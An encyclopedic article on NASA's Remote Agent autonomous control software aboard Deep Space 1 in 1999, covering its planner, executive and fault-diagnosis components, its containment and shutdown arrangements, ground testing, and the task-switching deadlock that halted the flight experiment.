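# The Remote Agent Experiment on NASA's Deep Space 1 (1999)

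## Why NASA built the Remote Agent and how its parts fitted together

The Remote Agent was a computer program for operating a spacecraft without step-by-step instructions from Earth. Engineers and artificial intelligence researchers at two NASA centres in California, the Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), developed it between 1995 and 1999. Ground controllers gave it goals. It planned how to meet them, sent the commands to carry out the plan, and looked for a repair when equipment appeared to fail. In May 1999 it ran aboard Deep Space 1, a small probe in orbit around the Sun, for about a day and then for six more hours later that week. JPL announced the test as the first time artificial intelligence software had been in primary command of a spacecraft.

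*Remote Agent Experiment*, the validation report that Bernard, Gamble and colleagues wrote for NASA in 2000, is the fullest account of the project. They were assessing their own work, so their judgments should be read alongside those of the mission's managers and of one team member who later quit JPL.

### Commanding by timed list

In the 1990s a deep-space probe normally followed a list of timed commands prepared on the ground. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, describes the routine. Mission planners first decided which observations the spacecraft would make and when, balancing the requests of competing investigations. Engineers then turned that plan into a sequence of dozens or hundreds of commands, such as opening a valve or turning the main antenna towards Earth. They often ran the sequence on a simulator and revised it if they disliked the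 predicted behaviour. The Deep Space Network, NASA's set of large dish antennas around the world, transmitted the finished list during a booked session, and a program on the spacecraft released each command at its set time.

Such a list allows for few surprises. If a component failed, fault-protection software on board could sometimes diagnose and correct the problem. Otherwise it cancelled the sequence and put the spacecraft into safe mode, which needs very little working hardware and can last for days or weeks while people on Earth decide what to do. The mission lost the activities on the cancelled list. Help could also be slow to arrive, because outside the booked sessions there was no guarantee that anyone was receiving the spacecraft's signal. JPL designed Cassini, its large Saturn probe, for eight hours of contact once a week except in busy periods. Distance added to the delay. When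 the Remote Agent took over Deep Space 1, the probe was nearly 120 million kilometres away, and a radio signal took between six and seven minutes each way.

Some manoeuvres cannot wait for instructions from Earth. Cassini had to fire its main engine to enter orbit around Saturn while the planet blocked its radio link, so its engineers wrote special software for that one event. If the engine shut down, the spacecraft would switch to the backup engine, restart the same sequence and recalculate how much of the burn remained. Pell and colleagues called Cassini the most autonomous spacecraft design to date, but they saw that this solution could not be reused elsewhere, because the software could not write a new sequence and the careful design work applied to only one phase of one mission.

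The conventional method also needed many people. Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998), in *The New Millennium Remote Agent*, put the ground crews of Cassini and the Jupiter probe Galileo at 100 to 300 people throughout each mission, and the cost of such missions at more than a billion dollars. They thought the crews had to be that large to respond reliably to extraordinary situations, not to do the routine work. By then NASA wanted missions that cost less than $100 million, took two or three years to develop and needed only a small team to operate. Cutting the crew without changing the method caused problems of its own. Sojourner, the rover that NASA landed on Mars in 1997, had a small crew, and within two months fatigue had led them to make commanding errors that lost scientific opportunities.

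### Deep Space 1

NASA started the New Millennium Program in 1994, under JPL's management, to deal with the cost of new technology. *Results from the Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Mission* (Rayman, Varghese and colleagues, 1999), which gives the mission managers' view, explains that the first science mission to fly a new device bears all the extra cost and risk. The program would take that risk on separate flights, made to test whether the devices worked. A technology had to be risky to qualify, and a failure that engineers could diagnose would count as a useful result, even if it destroyed the spacecraft. Few other NASA missions could have accepted unproven software on those terms.

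Deep Space 1, the program's first deep-space mission, left Cape Canaveral on 24 October 1998 with 12 new technologies aboard. One was its main engine, an ion engine that electrically charged xenon atoms and expelled them with a high voltage. The engine produced at most 92 millinewtons of thrust, roughly the weight of two sheets of office paper, so it had to run for weeks at a time to change the probe's course. Two others are relevant to the Remote Agent: a combined camera and spectrometer, and AutoNav, a program that worked out the probe's position without help from Earth.

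The Remote Agent was one of twelve technologies on Deep Space 1, but the mission could have met all its success criteria without switching it on. NASA Headquarters and JPL agreed that complete success required testing five specific technologies, including the ion engine, the camera and AutoNav, plus any three of six others, one of which was the Remote Agent.

### From a simulated Saturn to a six-day experiment

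The project began in early 1995, when spacecraft engineers at JPL challenged a group of artificial intelligence researchers at Ames and JPL to demonstrate a complete control system within five months. The engineers chose the hardest case they had, a simulated and scaled-down Cassini entering orbit around Saturn, and required the system to succeed despite any single failure. The prototype made and carried out a plan. It replanned after a wide variety of failures, some caused by unintended errors in the simulator, and still reached orbit in the time allowed. Pell and colleagues date this demonstration to October 1995, while Bernard and colleagues date it to November.

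Because of that result, the Remote Agent became part of Deep Space 1's planned flight software, the programs that run a spacecraft. Its developers worked inside the flight software team from December 1995. Douglas Bernard managed the work at JPL, with Pandu Nayak of Ames as deputy manager. Ron Garret, who developed the executive at JPL under the name Erann Gat, recalled long afterwards in *LISP in Space*, an episode of the podcast CoRecursive, that the Remote Agent was at first going to control the entire mission.

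That ambition ended in March 1997, when the Deep Space 1 project overhauled its software. It adopted the flight software of Mars Pathfinder (the lander that carried Sojourner) as its new basis and reduced the Remote Agent to an experiment of at most six days during the quiet cruise between planets. Bernard and colleagues report the change without giving a cause. Garret blamed management, saying that four teams from three institutions had come together with nobody really in charge of designing and integrating the whole system. Three of the four components were written in Lisp. The other, written in C, kept crashing in the early days, and reloading took about ten minutes each time. Garret also blamed his own bluntness, which had antagonised the veterans who knew how to run spacecraft. This is one participant's memory, and Garret had strong views about Lisp and C. But the official record gives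 some support to his account of the integration problems, because most of the problem reports that the team later filed on the executive concerned its connections with the other components.

Because of the demotion, the project also told the developers to minimize contact with the team that would fly the probe. After handing over a small interface program in December 1997, the developers had no significant dealings with that team until February 1999, three months before the experiment ran.

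Bernard and colleagues put the total cost of developing the Remote Agent at $8 million. The 1995 prototype cost $500,000. Development from December 1995 to March 1997, when the Remote Agent was still meant to be a permanent part of the spacecraft's flight software, cost $4.5 million. The reduced experiment cost the remaining $3 million, up to June 1999.

### One goal, followed from the ground to the camera

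Controllers gave the Remote Agent its goals in a file called the mission profile. The profile for the flight experiment held only two goals. One was to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours, and the other was to "Perform AutoNAV orbit determination (OD) activities for 1 hour every day".

Orbit determination means working out where the spacecraft is and where it is heading. AutoNav did this from photographs of asteroids. An asteroid's apparent position against the background stars depends on where the camera is, so AutoNav could use a series of photographs to calculate the spacecraft's path around the Sun. The goal does not specify any photographs, asteroids, times of day or pointing directions.

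A component called the mission manager selected the goals for the next few days and passed them to the Planner/Scheduler, or planner. The planner worked from a model, a written description of how the parts of the spacecraft behave and constrain one another. According to the model, orbit determination required pictures of asteroids, so the planner queried AutoNav for a list of suitable ones. Each asteroid required a series of images, and because the camera was fixed to the body of the probe, the whole spacecraft had to point at the asteroid throughout the series. If the spacecraft would be facing another way, the planner added a turn and obtained its likely duration from the attitude-control software, which governs the direction in which the spacecraft faces. Under the model, the spacecraft also couldn't take pictures while the ion engine was running, so the planner had to fit the two goals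 in the profile around each other.

The finished plan went to the Smart Executive. Its tasks were still fairly abstract. For "take navigation images", for example, the executive broke the task down into single commands and sent them one by one to the flight software, while checking that the camera stayed on. The flight software then operated the hardware, as it would have for commands from Earth.

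Livingstone, the third main component, handled diagnosis. It received a copy of each command the executive sent and readings from the spacecraft's sensors. Bernard and colleagues illustrate its work with the camera's power switch. When the executive commands the switch on, Livingstone predicts from its model that the switch sensor will show "on" and that current will flow. If the readings disagree with this prediction, it infers which failure most likely explains them. The executive then requests a repair, and Livingstone proposes one, such as repeating the command or resetting a device. Diagnosis and repair happen within the original task, and the plan stays in force as long as the task has enough spare time.

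If every repair fails and the camera is unusable, the executive abandons the plan, puts the spacecraft into a standby state, and sends the planner a description of the new situation. The planner makes another plan that meets the goals as far as the damaged spacecraft allows, and work resumes. Standby resembles the conventional safe mode, except that nobody on Earth has to end it. Engineers call this closed-loop control, because the software chooses its commands based on the observed state of the spacecraft instead of following a fixed list.

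### Models and engines

The planner assembled the procedure for that hour of orbit determination from separate statements about cameras, turns and engines, instead of using one written by a programmer. This was the main idea behind the design. Each component consisted of a general reasoning program, which the developers called an engine, and a model of the particular spacecraft. The reasoning engine searched the model for a plan or a diagnosis. For a new mission, engineers would write new models and keep the reasoning engines.

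Muscettola and colleagues wanted an alternative to conventional spacecraft software, which they explain is hard to reuse. To write software that diagnoses a failed thruster, for example, a programmer has to think through how the thrusters interact with the attitude controller, the star tracker, the valve electronics and the controller of the data link between them. The resulting code works only for that hardware. NASA's probes are mostly one of a kind, so the agency pays programmers to repeat this reasoning for every mission, and they make mistakes when they lose track of the interactions. The facts about the hardware that they reason from are much easier to reuse than the code. Programmers also can't work out every response in advance, because a long mission has too many possible combinations of failures to list.

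Bernard and colleagues also expected the Remote Agent to make better use of a project's operating rules. Engineers on conventional missions write down constraints such as "no pictures while thrusting", but at best use them to check command sequences that people have already written. The Remote Agent used the same constraints to compose the sequence. Its models were deliberately coarse, describing how subsystems affect one another but leaving out most of their internal detail, so engineers could write them early and expect them to remain valid as they learned more about the hardware. If all this worked, a mission would need fewer controllers and less antenna time, and would lose fewer days to safe mode.

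In practice, the separation was incomplete. The planner's search depended on hints tailored to the model, so engineers would have to rewrite those too for a new mission. The executive used models where it could, but its developers programmed it mainly with procedures in a specialised language. The three components also used different models of the same spacecraft, each built by a different group, so anyone who wanted to understand how the Remote Agent commanded the camera had to talk to three people. The builders called writing the mission profile a "black art" that only one or two team members could perform. This fell short of the aim of reducing a mission's dependence on specialists, and Bernard and colleagues listed simpler goal-writing among the improvements the software needed.

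### What it could command, and how to stop it

The Remote Agent commanded the ion engine, the camera, AutoNav, the attitude-control system and a set of power switches, and the flight software controlled everything else. "Primary command of a spacecraft" was therefore a generous description. Rayman and colleagues wrote that Deep Space 1 tested the Remote Agent "in a restricted case", as preparation for more ambitious flights.

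The Remote Agent also faced restrictions within those subsystems. Every turn had to keep the solar panels facing the Sun, and for the flight experiment the team allowed only two kinds of pointing: the main antenna at Earth or the camera at an asteroid. The Remote Agent could not switch the camera on or off, because the project worried about the thermal effects of turning it off after each use. The planner still scheduled the switching, but the commands never went to the hardware. Livingstone's model included some switches that the Remote Agent could not operate, so that it could request an end to the experiment if the electrical system entered a state it could not handle.

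Controllers could also decide how much to delegate. They could have the executive run a traditional command sequence, send up a plan they had prepared on the ground, or send only goals and leave the planning to the spacecraft.

The interface program of December 1997 made this containment possible. It was written in C, was aboard the probe from launch, and carried all traffic between the Remote Agent and the flight software. When it received a start message, it unpacked the Remote Agent into a reserved 32 megabytes of memory and ran it. A stop message shut the Remote Agent down in an orderly way, and an abort message killed it. When the Remote Agent was not running, the interface program discarded anything addressed to it, so the rest of the flight software could operate as if it were not there. Even when running, the Remote Agent had a very low priority on the processor, just below the program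 that released conventional timed commands.

Bernard and colleagues argued that such software posed no new kind of risk, because attitude control and fault protection also choose commands based on the spacecraft's current state, and engineers gain confidence in them by testing. The comparison holds for the principle of closed-loop control but is weaker on testing. The same researchers wrote that an autonomous system has far more possible behaviours than conventional flight software, too many to test exhaustively.

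A single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, could disable the Remote Agent completely. Fault protection stayed active throughout the flight experiment, but the team set the Remote Agent to react to trouble slightly earlier so that it had the first chance at a repair. If it took too long, fault protection would shut it down and handle the fault in the conventional way. The team saw only two ways the Remote Agent could still endanger the probe: it might use up memory, processor time or radio capacity, or it might send a harmful command before anything stopped it. They tested for overuse by making it run a script that deliberately consumed those resources. To guard against harmful commands, the engineers responsible for each subsystem read through the commands from rehearsals of the expected scenarios, and the team automatically checked those commands against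 the flight rules.

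## How it planned and diagnosed faults by searching models

Two searches produced the commands that the engineers checked. The planner looked for a schedule that met the goals without breaking any rule in its model. Livingstone looked for the combination of working and broken parts that best explained the sensor readings, and then for the least demanding repair. Both searches had far too many possibilities to examine one by one, so the design depended on discarding most of them early.

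### Timelines and tokens

*Planning in Interplanetary Space* (Jónsson, Morris and colleagues, 2000) formally describes the planner that flew. The planner represented the spacecraft as a set of variables that change over time, such as the direction the craft points or the state of the ion engine. Each variable's planned history is a timeline, made up of tokens that each fill a stretch of time with one activity or state. The engine's timeline might be "standby, thrusting, standby", and the pointing timeline "pointing at Earth, turning, pointing at an asteroid". Tokens on the same timeline follow one another, while different timelines run in parallel. The flight model had 18 timelines, including one for the planner's own working sessions.

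Most earlier planning programs separated actions, which change the world, from states, which last until an action changes them. The planner represented both the same way, as tokens. Muscettola and colleagues justify this with the example of a spacecraft that holds its direction by firing small thrusters. Holding a precise direction looks like a state, but it may require more frequent firing than a turn, which looks like an action and may need only a push at the start and another at the end.

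The model has rules for which other tokens must accompany a given token. In the thrusting rule that Bernard and colleagues print, the engine must be in standby immediately before and after thrusting, the spacecraft must point constantly in the required direction during it, and the activity uses 2,416 watts. A separate rule requires turns before and after constant pointing, so one thrusting token brings several others into the plan. The printed rule is probably simplified, because the flight experiment's list of tokens also includes starting the engine up and shutting it down.

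### Building a plan

The planner began with a plan that contained little more than the spacecraft's initial state and the goals. It then looked for a flaw, meaning anything that kept the plan from being complete. A token might not have a place on a timeline yet, or a rule might require a token that was missing. The planner might also still have to choose between alternatives that a rule allowed, or a quantity such as a start time might be too loosely defined.

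To remove the flaw, the planner added a token or a constraint. It then worked out how the addition narrowed the possible values of times and other quantities in the rest of the plan, a step called propagation. If any quantity had no possible values left, the plan contradicted itself, so the planner backtracked, undoing its most recent choice and trying another. Hand-written priorities determined which flaw it dealt with first. If it could not find a legal place for a requested asteroid observation, it rejected that goal and planned the rest.

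Constraints on time have a simple form:

lower bound ≤ later time − earlier time ≤ upper bound

An example with invented numbers shows how they work. Suppose the spacecraft has a 60-minute window for photographing an asteroid. It must first turn towards the asteroid. The turn takes exactly 20 minutes and cannot begin before the window opens. The pictures take exactly 15 minutes, cannot start until the turn ends, and must be finished by the time the window closes. Propagation gives the ranges in the middle column, in minutes after the window opens.

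| Event | Range in the plan | Range if the turn starts at minute 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn starts | 0 to 25 | 10 |
| Turn ends | 20 to 45 | 30 |
| Pictures start | 20 to 45 | 30 to 45 |
| Pictures end | 35 to 60 | 45 to 60 |

Suppose the planner also has to place 30 minutes of thrusting, and first puts it at the beginning of the window. The spacecraft must hold its direction while it thrusts, so the turn cannot start before minute 30. The turn then ends at minute 50 at the earliest and the pictures at minute 65, after the window has closed. The planner undoes that placement and puts the thrusting after the pictures, so the ranges in the table hold again.

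The planner left such ranges in the finished plan because a plan with a fixed time for every event would have failed at the first delay. Nobody could predict exactly how long the ion engine would take to start, for example. With ranges, the executive could pick the actual times during the flight and narrow the remaining ranges as it went, as the right-hand column shows. To let the executive do this quickly, the planner first converted the plan's time constraints into an equivalent set that needed as little propagation as possible. The planner could also include more periods of thrusting than the goal was likely to need, and the executive skipped the extra ones once the engine had thrust enough.

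Jónsson and colleagues proved that the planning procedure is complete, which means it can find a valid plan whenever one exists. The proof sets no limit on how long the search may take.

### How large the plans were

The plans in the flight experiment contained 15 to 25 activities for the executive, 50 to 80 tokens in all, and 90 to 134 constraints. Each plan took 50 to 90 minutes to generate, using about a quarter of the spacecraft's processor. Bernard and colleagues acknowledged that this was too slow for situations that require a new plan within seconds or a few minutes. For routine work, the planner avoided the delay by scheduling its own next session, so that it could prepare one plan while the executive carried out another. It could also schedule the session after activities that supplied information it needed, such as a new orbit calculation.

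During development the planner had handled larger problems, and Muscettola and colleagues reported plans of up to 156 tokens and 186 time constraints. To find a plan of that size, the planner examined 649 partial plans, about 64% of which lay on the path to the solution, so it backtracked fairly little.

Muscettola and colleagues used this result to dispute a common view among planning researchers at the time, that assembling plans from elementary rules was impractical for real problems. Practical planning programs mostly joined together task outlines that people had written in advance. Muscettola and colleagues thought Deep Space 1 had too many types of goal and too many operating modes for anyone to write and store all the outlines. Their figures show that the method could work on a real spacecraft problem. But the search was this efficient only when the hand-written priorities suited the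 problem, which changed late in the project.

### Where the planner broke down

Between April 1997 and April 1999 the team filed 580 problem reports. Of these, 233 concerned the planner, 100 the executive and 85 Livingstone. The rest concerned areas such as the simulator, communications and the interface program. Some reports requested changes or reminded people of checks to make, rather than describing bugs. About 45% of the planner's reports concerned its model of the spacecraft, and fewer than 10% concerned its general search engine.

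Many of the planner's problems appeared in the last four months, after its formal tests had ended. In the vast majority, the planner was working correctly but could not find a plan in the time allowed, because its search was "thrashing". A search that always undoes its latest choice first can spend hours trying every combination of later choices before it returns to an early mistake.

The immediate cause was that in March 1999 the team compressed a six-day scenario into two days, which removed the spare time between activities. The planner had usually been able to fit a new activity into a gap, but now it had to backtrack. The tests were also based on the assumption that turns would take at most 20 minutes, but some took more than an hour.

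The test generator also did not use the structure of the model. It covered combinations of two parameters at a time, but one of the failures depended on three: how long the engine took to start, how soon the next photography window opened, and how long the turn to the first asteroid lasted. Bernard and colleagues note that a single equation relating the three would have identified the dangerous cases.

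These failures mattered because no person could intervene between planning and execution, as Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) explain in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*. Smith and colleagues therefore had to test both for wrong plans and for failures to produce a plan.

It was too late to test every variation on the new schedule, so the team designed the two-day scenario to avoid the harmful combinations and concentrated on whether the planner could cope if a fault forced it to replan at an awkward moment. This could happen at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days, so the engineers used their knowledge of the model to identify 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change. They ran 88 tests that started at, near or between those times, and found two more bugs.

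The engineers calculated from the results that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of the possible starting times, or roughly 14 minutes out of the two days. They prepared a procedure for continuing the flight experiment if that happened. The ratio of 172,800 to 88 is about 2,000, or a little over three orders of magnitude, though Bernard and colleagues mistakenly describe it as "more than four orders of magnitude". The saving was still large, but the 0.5% figure depends on the engineers' list of boundaries being complete. If they had missed one, the tests could easily have missed the failures around it.

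### Livingstone's models

Livingstone had a different kind of model. It described 57 components of the spacecraft and listed the modes each could be in. A power switch, for example, could be on, off, popped on, popped off, stuck on, stuck off or unknown. The model also included the sensors, so a faulty sensor could explain a strange reading.

The model included a general description of how the component behaves in each mode. A closed valve, for example, has no flow in or out. Programs called monitors converted sensor readings into equally general categories, so a current of 0.3 amps became "non-zero". Muscettola and colleagues found these coarse descriptions adequate for diagnosis and easier to write than numerical equations, although critics had argued that they were too vague for practical use. The coarse descriptions also let Livingstone reason with true-or-false statements, which a computer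 can process quickly.

The model listed how each component could change mode. For example, the command "off" moved a healthy switch from on to off. Other changes were failures, each with a probability.

### Finding the likeliest explanation

Williams and Nayak (1996), in *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*, treat diagnosis as an optimization problem. After each command, every component has undergone either its normal change or one of its failures. Livingstone must choose one of these for every component, in such a way that the resulting state of the spacecraft is consistent with the readings. Among all the consistent choices, it wants the most probable. Williams and Nayak apply Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a set of changes once the readings are known:

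p(changes | readings) ∝ p(readings | changes) × p(changes)

The last factor is the probability of those changes before taking the sensor readings into account. The factor before it is 0 if the changes would contradict the readings, and 1 if the changes must produce the readings according to the model. If the model allows the readings but doesn't require them, the factor is between 0 and 1, and Williams and Nayak admit that it is hard to estimate.

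Checking every combination was impractical, so Livingstone examined combinations in order of probability and used contradictions to skip large groups of them. The idea comes from *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987), which illustrates it with a circuit of three multipliers and two adders. Two of the multipliers and one adder should together produce 12, but the measured output is 10, so those three parts cannot all be working. De Kleer and Williams call such a set a conflict. It rules out every explanation in which all three parts work, whatever it assumes about the rest of the circuit.

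Williams and Nayak tested the method on the 1995 Cassini simulation, whose model had 80 components with an average of 3.5 modes each. Even three modes each would allow about 10^38 combinations. In seven failure scenarios, Livingstone checked between 4 and 16 combinations before reaching a diagnosis, which took 1.5 to 5.5 seconds on a workstation. The engineers had chosen these failures, but the results show how much searching the conflicts avoided.

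Suppose the executive commands the camera's power switch off, but the switch's sensor still reads "on". The switch and its sensor cannot both be working, so they form a conflict. Either failure would explain the reading. If, to use invented figures, the switch sticks on once in 1,000 commands and the sensor sticks on three times in 1,000, the sensor fault is three times as likely. Livingstone would therefore diagnose a sensor fault and infer that the camera is off.

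If the same line also has a current sensor and powers only the camera, a "non-zero" reading from that sensor creates a second conflict, between the switch and the current sensor. A stuck switch explains both sensor readings by itself, and its probability is still 1 in 1,000. If the switch did turn off, both sensors must be wrong. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for the current sensor, the probability that both are wrong is 3 in a million, so the stuck switch is now over 300 times as likely.

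### Choosing a repair

Livingstone used the same model and search method to find repairs. The executive specified the conditions it needed, such as the camera being off, and Livingstone searched for the lowest-cost commands that would achieve them, using costs from the model. Resetting the electronics that drive a valve, for instance, had a lower cost than switching them off and on again. In the simulated Cassini, some valves were operated by an explosive charge and could change position only once, so a good repair fired as few of them as possible.

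In Williams and Nayak's formal version, a repair must work in every state that the spacecraft might be in according to the diagnosis, so an exact diagnosis is sometimes unnecessary. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a thruster valve that sticks closed. Livingstone had no valve position sensors. It could infer from an error in the spacecraft's direction that one of a particular pair of valves had stuck, but not which one. Switching to another attitude-control mode dealt with the problem in either case.

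The 1996 version considered only commands that would achieve the goal in a single step. Williams and Nayak's *A Reactive Planner for a Model-Based Executive* describes Burton, a planner that removed this restriction. Burton finds the first action of a longer repair, corrects for anything unexpected after each step, and avoids irreversible actions unless a repair requires them.

### Failures that nobody foresaw

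Nearly every component in the flight model had an "unknown" mode, which placed no restriction on the component's behavior and so was consistent with any reading. Williams (2003), in a lecture at MIT, describes this as suspending the constraints on a component. The mode let Livingstone conclude that a component had failed even if no engineer had imagined the failure.

The unknown mode had to be improbable, or Livingstone would have used it to explain every fault. When Williams and Nayak tested Livingstone on standard electronic circuits, they gave the mode a probability of 0.002, against 0.099 for the familiar faults. The mode is also little help in choosing a repair, because it doesn't predict what the broken part will do next. The engineers gave the three main power lines no failure modes at all, not even the unknown one, because they considered such a failure too unlikely, and too deadly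 to the spacecraft, to be worth diagnosing. Livingstone therefore could not have diagnosed a failure in one of those lines, whatever the sensors showed.

A more serious limitation arose when two explanations were almost equally likely, because the version of Livingstone on Deep Space 1 seems to have tracked only one. Bernard and colleagues list tracking several likely states among the improvements made after the flight. The version described in the 1996 paper had already followed several likely histories of the spacecraft at once, keeping two or three for each failure in the Cassini simulation.

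In the camera example without a current sensor, such a program would record that the switch sensor was faulty and the camera was off. With the invented figures, it would be wrong about one time in four. The later version keeps the stuck switch as a second possibility. If new readings rule out all the states it has kept, it goes back over the earlier commands and possible failures to find a state it had left out as too unlikely.

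## How the executive ran plans, and the timing error that stopped it in flight

The executive carried out a plan by switching the processor rapidly between many tasks, so it could keep the ion engine thrusting, watch a power switch and wait for the next plan in the same minute. Software of this kind can contain errors that appear only if the processor switches tasks at exactly the wrong moment, and one such error stopped the flight experiment.

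### From activities to commands

Unlike a timed command list, the executive could wait for events. For example, it could hold a command until the spacecraft confirmed the previous one. Its developers wrote the procedures in ESL (Execution Support Language), a set of Lisp extensions created at JPL. An ESL procedure specified a state and one or more methods to achieve it, and the executive selected the method that fit the spacecraft's condition at the time.

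Bernard and colleagues include the procedure for running the ion engine at a given level of thrust. If the engine is in standby, the executive makes sure that the necessary electronics have power, sends the thrust level and waits for confirmation. It switches attitude control to the mode that steers by tilting the engine only after that confirmation, because tilting has no effect without thrust. If the engine is already thrusting, a single command changes the level. In any other condition, the procedure reports a failure.

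The executive had to maintain states as well as achieve them, because most activities needed a state to last. If the plan required a device to be on for an hour and it shut off after ten minutes, the executive had to turn it back on.

Tasks running at the same time could also need incompatible states, as when one needed the camera on while another was about to turn it off. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues) describes how the executive prevented such conflicts. Before a task tried to bring about a property, such as "camera switch on", it had to lock that property in a shared table. A separate database recorded which properties currently held on the spacecraft, according to the monitors and Livingstone. A background task called the daemon compared the table with the database whenever either changed. If a task had locked and achieved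 "switch on" but the database now listed the switch as off, the executive interrupted every task that depended on the switch being on.

### Repair the fault or replace the plan

The executive then tried to restore the broken property. It could run a prewritten recovery procedure, such as resending the command, or request a repair from Livingstone. Livingstone supplied one action at a time and checked the sensor readings after each. Once the property held again, the executive restarted the suspended commands and the plan continued.

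If the activity's deadline passed, or if Livingstone could not generate another repair, the executive put the spacecraft in standby and requested a new plan. It discarded the rest of the old plan because later activities might also depend on the broken equipment. The flight software did not class standby as a fault, so entering standby did not trigger its own fault protection.

The team rehearsed both responses on the ground with a simulated fault in the camera's power switch. At the end of a photography session the plan required the camera to be turned off, but the switch appeared to be stuck on. The executive and Livingstone tried several times to turn the camera off before treating the switch as permanently stuck. The planner then produced a plan that left the camera on.

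A local repair could also cause a new fault elsewhere. Deep Space 1 had one set of gimbals, or pivoting mounts, for tilting its engine and another for keeping its solar panels facing the Sun. Both sets communicated with the main computer through the same electronics board. If the computer lost contact with the engine gimbals, one remedy was to switch the board off and on, but this also temporarily cut off control of the solar panels. Bernard and colleagues conclude that a repair must account for everything else the spacecraft is doing, and may itself be a complicated plan involving several subsystems. The executive could therefore give Livingstone a list of states to preserve as well as the state to restore.

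### How two tasks came to wait for each other

On 18 May 1999 a deadlock stopped the executive from carrying out its plan, although the rest of the Remote Agent was still running. In a deadlock, two tasks each wait for a signal that only the other can send.

Tasks in the executive coordinated through events. A task with nothing to do could wait for an event and resume when another task signaled that event. But a signal reached only the tasks that were waiting at that moment. To keep busy tasks from missing signals, the developers gave each event a counter that went up by one with every signal. Before waiting, a task compared the counter with the value it had last recorded. If the two differed, a signal had arrived in the meantime, and the task continued without waiting.

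Havelund and colleagues published the faulty code with its names changed. In simplified form, one of the two tasks, here called A, repeated these steps for ever:

```
if my_count equals event1's counter:
    wait for event1
my_count := event1's counter
signal event2
```

The other task, B, signalled event 1 but needed event 2 from A before it could continue. A's code checks and waits in separate steps, and the processor could switch tasks between them. Suppose event 1's counter is 7 and A last recorded 7.

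1. A compares the two numbers. They match, so its next step will be to wait.
2. Before A starts waiting, the processor switches to B.
3. B signals event 1. The counter goes up to 8, but no task is waiting for the signal.
4. B finishes its work and waits for event 2.
5. The processor switches back to A, which starts waiting for event 1 without checking the counter again.

A is waiting for event 1 before it signals event 2, and B is waiting for event 2 before it signals event 1 again. Slightly different timing would have been harmless. If B had sent its signal just before step 1, A would have found 8 instead of 7 and skipped the wait. If B had sent it just after A started waiting, the signal would have woken A.

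The fix is to put the check and the wait inside a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt. B's signal must then come either before the check, when the counter reveals it, or after A has started waiting, when A can receive it. Visser, Havelund and colleagues report in *Model Checking Programs* that the same pattern appeared in several places in the code and that a critical section protected all the others. The developers evidently knew about the danger but missed one place.

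The published accounts differ on which two tasks were involved. Bernard and colleagues say both belonged to the executive, while Visser and colleagues label them "Planner" and "Executive" in their reconstruction. Both accounts give the same order of events.

### Why ground tests missed it

The team tested the Remote Agent on a series of testbeds, from ordinary workstations to a near copy of the spacecraft's electronics.

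| Testbed | What it contained | Ready | Formal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix workstations | The team's own simple simulator | August 1997 | 269 tests of the planner, repeated for six releases |
| Babybed | A faster processor than the spacecraft's, with the same simulator | February 1998 | More than 300, repeated for six releases |
| Radbed | The flight type of processor, with the same simulator | April 1998 | Tests from the Babybed set |
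| Papabed | The flight type of processor, the real flight software and simulated hardware | November 1998 | 10, run once |
| Hotbench | Spare flight hardware and simulators | March 1999 | 10, repeated for two releases |
| Deep Space 1 testbed | Spare flight hardware and simulators | April 1999 | 2, on the final release |

The team did most of its testing on the simplest testbeds because they were available and fast. Their simulator could skip ahead through quiet periods, so a six-day scenario took less than an hour. The testbeds with real flight software or hardware ran in real time, and other Deep Space 1 engineers needed them too. The team ran only ten tests in four weeks on the Hotbench. Even a small variation could be slow to test. For example, to see how the Remote Agent handled a thruster failure during a turn, engineers had to run the scenario for six hours before the first turn began.

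The team therefore tested variations on the expected scenario, mostly on the simpler machines. It reasoned that the results would carry over to the more realistic testbeds because the Remote Agent exchanged the same messages with the flight software on all of them. This was sensible for commands and fault responses, but not for the timing of switches between tasks, which depends on the operating system, the processor and whatever other programs are running. The developers had to change how Lisp switched between tasks because the original method relied on frequent interruptions that the flight software's design did not allow.

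According to Havelund and colleagues, the deadlock never appeared in over 300 hours of testing on JPL's flight testbed. Bernard and colleagues add that the race between the two tasks had occurred thousands of times on the various ground machines, and the tasks had always run in an order that avoided the deadlock. Pecheur, in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, explains that such a record offers limited reassurance because concurrent tasks can run in different orders on the same inputs, so a program that passes a test once may fail the identical test the next time.

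Closer inspection of the test results could not have solved this problem, because it would have covered only the orders of events that happened to occur in the tests. A group at JPL loaded the messages from about 60 test runs into a database, searched them for violations of the flight rules and for messages out of order, and found none.

The choice of what to test also made errors in the executive easier to miss. The team concentrated on testing the models of the spacecraft and assumed that those tests would exercise the general-purpose engines too. Bernard and colleagues defend this approach for code that has worked unchanged for years, but admit that newer code needed more testing. They call the test programme rigorous, but Havelund and colleagues point out that because the Remote Agent was an experiment, NASA did not hold it to the standards for flight software.

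### The change board

As the flight approached, the team no longer fixed every bug it found. From January 1999, a board of senior team members reviewed each proposed change, down to the lines of code involved, and voted on it. The Deep Space 1 project later added its own board. The team's board rejected 18 of 66 requests (27%) and became stricter over time, rejecting six of the last ten.

Any fix changed a program that had already been through several rounds of tests, and there was less and less time to repeat them. The board often preferred to leave a known bug in place and choose a scenario that would not trigger it. This works for a bug that depends on the goals or the timetable, but it would have helped much less with the deadlock, because scenario writers don't control when the processor switches tasks.

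### The search with SPIN in 1997

Two years before the flight, researchers at Ames had tried model checking, a method designed to find such errors. It examines every state that a simplified version of a program can reach. The checker follows both possibilities wherever the processor could switch tasks, and it records the states it has visited to avoid repeating work. If it finds a state that violates a specified requirement, it prints the sequence of steps that led there.

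In April and May 1997 the researchers applied the model checker SPIN to the part of the executive that handled locks. They reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model in SPIN's language, with only a few tasks and properties. Writing the model took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about one more week. Most of that time was human work, since SPIN typically explored 3,000 to 200,000 states in 20 seconds or less.

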